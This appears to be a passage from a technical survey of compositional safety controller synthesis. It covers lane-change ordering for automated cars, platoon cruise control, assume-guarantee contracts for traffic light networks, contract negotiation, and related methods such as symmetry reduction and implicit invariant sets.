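A car may also not know which other cars are about to change lanes. Suppose a car in the right lane wants to move to the middle lane, and a car level with it in the left lane might do the same. Without communication, the first car has to allow for every combination of lane changes that others could make at the same time, so it often has to stay in its lane. Rutledge and colleagues made the cars less cautious by letting them decide in order from front to back. Each car sees what the cars ahead are doing, and the cars behind must give way to it. If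 two cars are level, the one in the slower lane gives way.

They tested both versions in a five-lane simulation where one controlled car tried to drive at 15 m/s for 50 seconds. Over 25 random arrangements of traffic, it covered 351.9 metres on average without the ordering and 415.3 metres with it, an increase of 18%. Neither version behaved unsafely. The ordering did not help in every run, because the controller planned lane changes only one step ahead and could get stuck behind a slow car. The other cars followed a model that sets their speeds but does not make them change lane. The experiment therefore measures how much distance the car loses by being cautious, but does not test whether real drivers would give way.

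In a second experiment, ten computer processors could pass jobs to one another, and a processor failed if its queue grew too long. When each processor allowed for every possible transfer by the others, the group accepted 268.6 jobs on average and had no failures. With an agreed order, it accepted 302.7, also without failures. When the processors were not cautious enough to consider that others might send jobs to the same place, there were on average 148 safety violations per run, and the group accepted only 262.2 jobs because overloaded processors had to refuse new work.

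Rutledge and colleagues then applied the rules to recordings of 110,516 vehicles on German motorways and counted how often a supervisor would have overridden the human driver. The self-safety rule would have done so at 10.1% of the data points, and the responsibility rule at 28.0% without the ordering and 2.3% with it. The recordings contain no crashes, so fewer overrides are better, and the ordering makes the responsibility rule more practical. But a supervisor that intervened in a tenth of ordinary driving would still be intrusive. The safe sets also assume that the car ahead accelerates and brakes within the middle 95% of the observed range, so the guarantee does not cover more extreme cases, including the hardest braking.

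### Platoons

A platoon is a line of automated vehicles that drive close together behind a leader to save road space and fuel. The platoon results in this section come from groups other than Ozay's. In *Provably Safe Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons*, Sadraddini, Sivaranjani, Gupta and Belta compared a joint controller with separate ones. The vehicles must never collide, the platoon must not exceed a length L, and the leader's speed must stay within a given range.

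For the joint controller, Sadraddini and colleagues computed an invariant set for the whole platoon by solving one linear program. With N followers there are 2N + 1 state variables. The computation required grows only polynomially with N, but they still considered it too much for very long platoons. Their alternative uses separable sets, for which they cite Nilsson and Ozay. Each follower is assigned its own section of road, measured from the leader, and must stay in it. Each follower's set then has only two state variables, regardless of the platoon's length.

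The sections rule out many safe arrangements. With two followers, vehicles 4.5 metres long and L = 10 metres, there is 1 metre of free space to share. The joint controller may divide this metre between the two gaps in any way and change the division at any time. With separate sections, each follower has half a metre of its own, which leaves half of the safe arrangements. For N followers the fraction left is N!/Nᴺ, which is 1.5% for six. No other division into sections would leave a larger fraction.

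A second loss comes from the leader, whose motion affects every follower's relative position. A follower has to match the leader's acceleration as well as correct its own position. Sadraddini and colleagues therefore reserved half of each vehicle's ±3 m/s² acceleration range for the leader's manoeuvres, leaving ±1.5 m/s² for a follower's corrections. They also doubled the range of the disturbances, because a disturbance to either the leader or the follower changes the distance between them. The separate designs treat these doubled disturbances as independent, although the leader's part is the same for every follower.

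The comparison measured the largest disturbance each design could withstand. At the same vehicle density, the separate controllers withstood less than the joint one, so they need wider gaps to cope with the same disturbance. The joint controller also withstood more in a longer platoon, rising from 0.23 times a reference disturbance with two followers in 10 metres to 0.29 times with six in 30 metres. A longer platoon cannot help the separate controllers, because at a fixed density each follower's local problem is the same.

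However, a design can exclude most of the safe arrangements without tolerating less disturbance. Sadraddini and colleagues sketched a proof that the two designs withstand exactly the same disturbance if the followers are identical and no disturbance acts on the leader. The leader can then hold a constant speed, which removes the coupling between the vehicles' motions. The road sections still exclude nearly all the arrangements of a six-follower platoon, but the excluded arrangements do not help against disturbances. The reduced tolerance therefore comes from how the separate designs handle the leader's motion.

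Computing the controllers takes a constant amount of computation per vehicle, but the vehicles must still communicate. Each follower must know its position and speed relative to the leader, and the leader's current acceleration. Sadraddini and colleagues noted that delays in a long platoon could make this difficult, and left controllers that use only information from nearby vehicles to later work.

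Liu and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers*, also used a platoon as their example, computing a safety controller for each subsystem and then combining the controllers. They criticised Nilsson and Ozay's method because its relaxed optimisation can miss safe options, and they aimed for local controllers that are close to maximal. A maximal controller permits every input compatible with staying safe forever. Their algorithm approximates the largest local invariant set from outside and from inside. The outer approximation uses a tolerance δ, and the algorithm either correctly reports that no invariant set exists or finds a set that is invariant up to δ.

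Liu and Zamani also state that combining maximal local controllers gives the maximal controller for the whole system. When the subsystems are coupled, this cannot mean maximal among all joint controllers. In the two-subsystem example with b = 0.1, suppose the acceptable range of each state is |xᵢ| ≤ 3. If each local design has to allow for its neighbour being anywhere in that range, the largest interval it can keep is |xᵢ| ≤ 1.5. Computing the two intervals together gave |xᵢ| ≤ 2, because each design then had to allow only for the states its neighbour will actually visit. The joint controller's hexagon reached 3. A better local algorithm removes the losses within each subsystem's own problem, but not those caused by the assumptions about its neighbours.

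## Traffic networks and other very large systems: contracts and their alternatives

The parts of a road network affect each other only when a junction sends vehicles to the roads beyond it, or when those roads have no space and hold traffic back. A contract between neighbouring areas can therefore be based on limits for a few flows, however many roads and traffic lights each area contains.

*Formal Synthesis for Traffic Control* (Arcak, Belta and Horowitz, 2015) described such agreements as supply and demand contracts. Each area must send at most a certain number of vehicles per period and keep a minimum amount of space free for vehicles coming the other way. The designer of an area adds these obligations to the area's own requirements.

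Uncongested traffic is also monotone, meaning that under the same light settings, adding vehicles now never reduces the number on any road later. One simulation with the fullest roads and the heaviest demand therefore covers every milder case. Monotonicity can fail where a congested road splits, because a driver waiting to enter a full branch blocks drivers behind who want the other branch. More vehicles on one branch can then mean fewer on the other. Such a network is only mixed monotone, which means its model separates into increasing and decreasing effects. Two evaluations of the separated model still bound all possible next states.

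The traffic controllers described here come from groups other than Ozay's. Ozay and Liren Yang studied mixed monotonicity itself and found sufficient conditions for it that are broad enough to suggest the property is very common.

### A contract between parts of a city

Sadraddini, Rudan and Belta (2017), in *Formal Synthesis of Distributed Optimal Traffic Control Policies*, applied contracts to a network of 84 one-way road links, inspired by Boston and Cambridge. Three bridges connect its two urban areas. Each link holds up to 40 vehicles and can release up to 15 in a 20-second time step. The number leaving a link is

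f = min{vehicles on the link, number the light allows, space available downstream}.

The main requirement is that the last term never limits the flow, so that no vehicle has to wait for space. There are also four local requirements. For example, one bridge may never hold more than 100 vehicles, and all the lights at one junction must regularly turn red together so that pedestrians can cross diagonally.

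Sadraddini and colleagues used an optimisation to divide the network into four areas, cutting as few connections as possible while keeping conflicting lights in the same area. To find the contracts, they looked for a repeating schedule of lights for the whole network. The schedule has to meet every requirement under the heaviest demand, and each link must end the cycle with no more vehicles than it had at the start. Because uncongested traffic is monotone, a network that starts with fewer vehicles than in this worst case and follows the same schedule will always stay below it.

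Suppose, for example, that at most 5 vehicles arrive at a link per step and that its light is green in one step out of three. If the link holds 15 vehicles when the light turns green, all of them leave and at most 5 arrive. The two red steps add at most 10 more, which brings the count back to at most 15. The link's contract can therefore guarantee that at most 15 vehicles leave in the green step and none in the other two. A guarantee that did not vary with time would have to allow 15 in every step, so the next area's controller would have to handle three times the traffic that can arrive.

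Kim, Arcak and Seshia (2015) had used contracts with constant limits for traffic networks. Sadraddini and colleagues considered that approach conservative and computationally demanding, so they let the limits change over the cycle, which requires all the areas to share a clock. For the 84-link network, the solver found a six-step schedule in 8.6 seconds, and the flows between areas in that schedule became the contracts.

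Each area's controller can depart from the schedule as long as it keeps its contracts. At every step it plans 11 steps ahead to reduce delay and applies the first step of the plan. Sadraddini and colleagues proved that if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. They compared this design with others over 45 steps, or 15 minutes of traffic:

| Controller | Total delay (vehicles × steps) | Average computation per step | Longest computation |
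|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed schedule | 4,786 | none | none |
| Joint controller | 2,878 | 86.7 s | 1,762 s |
| Separate controllers with contracts | 3,216 | 0.17 s | 0.93 s |
| Separate controllers that also agree on the clock | 3,112 | 1.21 s | 7.09 s |

The joint controller is unusable in practice because it can need almost half an hour to choose lights for the next 20 seconds. The separate controllers cause 12% more delay than the joint one but a third less than the fixed schedule. Part of the extra delay arises because each area prepares for the most traffic that its neighbours may send. The areas can avoid some of this delay by communicating and jumping to the point in the cycle that best suits current traffic. They jumped seven times in the simulation, mainly to help one heavily loaded area. The 12% figure comes from a single traffic scenario, and the joint controller planned only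 11 steps ahead, so the loss compared with the best possible controller could be larger.

If a suitable schedule exists, splitting the network into areas cannot make the problem unsolvable. The schedule uses no measurements, so each area can follow its own part without knowing what the others are doing, unlike the controllers in the two-subsystem example with b = 0.6.

The guarantee applies to a model that treats traffic as a fluid with known limits on demand. It does not cover VISSIM, a more detailed simulator that represents individual vehicles, but Sadraddini and colleagues also tested the controllers there, and they met all the requirements. Under a joint controller that planned ahead without the guarantee, the network became congested after about 25 steps.

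In *Constructive Formal Control Synthesis through Abstraction and Decomposition*, Kim (2019) went further by letting a contract's terms change while the system runs. His example coordinates the lights that control entry to a freeway with the neighbouring streets.

### Who chooses the contract

Sadraddini and colleagues found all the contracts by solving one problem for the whole network, as Nilsson and Ozay did with matrix inequalities. In the worst case, the time needed to solve the traffic problem grows exponentially with network size. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* instead adjusts the contracts of linear subsystems until they are compatible.

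The designer chooses a basic shape for each subsystem's set, such as one computed by ignoring the coupling. The shape is a zonotope, a symmetric set formed by adding line segments in several directions, and the contract parameters are the segment lengths. For any choice of parameters, a linear program for each subsystem computes how far the set it can guarantee extends beyond the set specified in its contract. The contracts are compatible when these amounts sum to zero.

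In the two-subsystem example with b = 0.1, suppose that both subsystems first promise to stay within 0.3 of zero. The neighbour's push and the disturbance can add up to 0.43, so neither subsystem can promise less than 0.43, and each has a shortfall of 0.13. For subsystem 1, the shortfall is

0.4 + 0.1r₂ − r₁.

Subsystem 1's shortfall would shrink if r₁ were larger or r₂ smaller, while subsystem 2's would shrink with the opposite changes. The algorithm resolves this conflict by using the sum of the two shortfalls. Increasing either bound by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.009, so the algorithm increases both until the sum reaches zero, when each bound is about 0.44.

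The total shortfall is a convex function of the parameters, so the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. If the minimum is above zero, no contract of that form passes the test, and the algorithm repeats the search with more complicated sets. The subsystems exchange only their parameters and the directions of change that would reduce their own shortfalls.

*Compositional Synthesis for Linear Systems via Convex Optimization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2022), a later and more general version, compares on random networks the negotiation, joint design and a single program for all the contracts. With 50 state variables, joint design took 194 seconds, the single program 1.0 second and the negotiation 0.56 seconds. With 500, joint design timed out, the single program took 577 seconds and the negotiation took 11. Only the negotiation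 could handle 10,000 variables, which took 153 seconds.

The 2020 version handled 20,000 variables in 217 seconds, but the coupling between each pair of subsystems was 100,000 times weaker than in the smallest network. The coupling had to be weaker to keep the problem solvable, because putting more subsystems in the same area gives each one more neighbours. The 2022 tests also weakened the coupling as the networks grew. In the largest network, a typical subsystem's neighbours can together push it by at most about 0.02 per step, while the outside disturbance can reach 0.1. The tests therefore show that the computation scales, but not that contracts exist for large systems with strong coupling.

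Ghasemi and colleagues argue that negotiation is no more conservative than solving for all the contracts in one program. They do not make the same claim about joint design, which they compared with negotiation on computing time but not on the size of the safe sets. In a simulated four-area power network, they also let the areas renegotiate as conditions changed. If communication fails, each area can keep using the last agreed contract.

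In *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025) start from each subsystem's resilience, which they define as the size of the largest disturbance under which it still meets its requirement. In the two-subsystem example with b = 0.1, if each controller applies u = −x/2 and must keep its state within 2, a subsystem at the edge of this range can tolerate a push of 0.2 from its neighbour. Each unit of the neighbour's state pushes by 0.1, so the neighbour must also stay within 2. The algorithm adds such a limit to the neighbour's requirements, calculates the neighbour's resilience, and alternates between the subsystems until nothing changes.

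This method can handle nonlinear systems and requirements such as reaching a target at a given time. In one example, five units of a direct-current power grid had to bring their voltages within 45 volts of the nominal 450 volts at step 15. For two subsystems, Monir and colleagues proved that the final assumptions are the largest of those that limit every component of the disturbance equally. With three or more subsystems, the designer must decide how to divide each subsystem's tolerance among its neighbours, and the assumptions may not be the largest.

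The method checks subsystems whose behaviour is already fixed, and only over a finite number of steps. It does not yet design controllers. When a subsystem must reach a target by a deadline, the method estimates resilience from random samples, so the guarantee is statistical, with 95% confidence in the linear example.

### Are contracts inherently conservative?

In *Compositional Abstraction-Based Synthesis for Interconnected Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and colleagues (2020) wrote that assume-guarantee methods "generally suffer from the underlying conservatism", referring to both the contracts of Smith, Nilsson and Ozay and the convex method above.

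Saoud and colleagues first design a controller for each subsystem as if its neighbours will do whatever is most helpful, whereas contracts assume the worst case. This step rules out only states and actions that would be unsafe even with the neighbours' full cooperation. They then combine the states and actions that remain and design a joint controller within them. They proved that this controller permits exactly the same actions as one designed jointly from the start, provided that the safety requirement is a separate set for each subsystem.

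The method loses nothing in this step, but it still leaves a joint problem, which the first stage may not make any smaller. Suppose both states in the two-subsystem example must stay within 5 of zero, with b = 0.1. The first stage keeps even x₁ = 5, because a neighbour at −5 would push it inwards by 0.5, and the full input and the worst disturbance would then bring it to 4.9. The first stage therefore removes no states, although (5, 5) is unsafe.

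Saoud and colleagues apply the method to continuous systems by replacing each subsystem with a finite model and then combining the models. For a five-unit power grid with five voltage levels per unit, this took about 33 minutes, compared with 13 hours for modelling the whole grid at once. Both approaches gave a controller covering all 3,125 combinations of levels, but the one from the combined models had 40% fewer transitions because allowing for mismatches between the models makes them less precise. Each additional unit multiplies the number of combinations by five, so a hundred-unit grid would still be far too large to handle.

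The newer contract methods partly address the objection. They reduce the loss from a badly chosen contract, and with time-varying traffic contracts a controller need not prepare for flows that cannot occur. But negotiation cannot find a contract where none exists, as at b = 0.6, or recover the states that separate intervals exclude at b = 0.1.

### Ozay's methods without contracts

Ozay's group has also made large problems manageable without splitting them into subsystems with contracts. These methods rely on other kinds of structure.

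Nilsson and Ozay used symmetry to control large collections of similar devices, such as air conditioners. Each device must keep its room within a temperature range, while the electricity grid limits how many can run at once. The devices do not affect each other's temperatures, and it does not matter which ones are running. The controller can therefore track how many devices are in each part of the temperature range instead of tracking each device. If the range is divided into 100 parts, the controller needs about 100 counts for each operating mode, regardless of the number of devices.

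Suppose 9,000 devices each need to run in one step out of three, and at most 3,000 may run at once. Three groups of 3,000 taking turns would meet both requirements. With a fixed contract for each device, only 3,000 could ever be allowed to switch on. The method loses some precision by dividing the temperature range into cells, tolerates only small differences between devices, and cannot handle requirements that depend on which particular devices are running.

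Input delays make even a small system large. The usual solution is to add every input that has not yet taken effect to the list of state variables. Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020) showed that for linear systems with a known delay, a problem with the original number of variables is enough. The single-variable example shows how. With a delay of one step, it becomes

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t−1) + d(t).

Let z(t) = 1.2x(t) + u(t−1), which predicts the next state without its disturbance. Then

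z(t+1) = 1.2z(t) + u(t) + 1.2d(t).

This equation has no delay, but its disturbance can be as large as 0.48 instead of 0.4. The controller can keep z within 2.6 of zero. The state x = 3 is therefore safe if the pending input is −1, but not if it is 0.

The reduction loses no safe states, but the delay itself makes some states unsafe. With a delay of five steps, the disturbance in the new equation can reach almost 1. This leaves too little of the input for any controller to keep the state bounded.

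Anevlavis, Liu, Ozay and Tabuada developed implicit invariant sets, which avoid the repeated calculations of the classical algorithm. Each element of such a set is a safe state paired with a plan that keeps it safe, and the plan must eventually repeat. In the single-variable example without delay, suppose the controller always aims for the same point v, so that u = v − 1.2x and the next state is v + d. The first input is allowed if |v − 1.2x| ≤ 1. All later inputs are allowed if 0.2|v| + 0.48 ≤ 1, or |v| ≤ 2.6. Together, these two inequalities define an invariant set of pairs (x, v). A suitable v exists for every x with |x| ≤ 3, so the method recovers the whole safe interval in one step.

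In larger systems, finding all the safe states explicitly would mean eliminating the plan from the inequalities, which can take a great deal of computation. The controller can instead solve a small optimisation problem for the current state. The group reported results for systems with up to 200 state variables. The method requires a linear system whose inputs can steer all its state variables, and it leaves out states that need a longer plan than the designer allowed. With disturbances, it may miss other safe states too. Unlike a set of local controllers, the resulting controller generally needs the state of the whole system.

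Ozay's project on symmetry also includes a two-level design for systems that learn. A learning layer is meant to improve performance, and a lower layer overrides its unsafe actions, much as a safe set can be used to supervise a car's controller. The safety guarantee depends only on the lower layer, so engineers can retrain the learning layer without proving safety again.

A conservative safe set makes the lower layer intervene more often. In the single-variable example, if the learning layer chooses u = 0 at x = 1.5, the next state is at most 2.2. The lower layer allows this choice if it uses the full safe interval, |x| ≤ 3. If it uses the smaller invariant interval, |x| ≤ 2, it must override the choice and apply an input u of at most −0.2.
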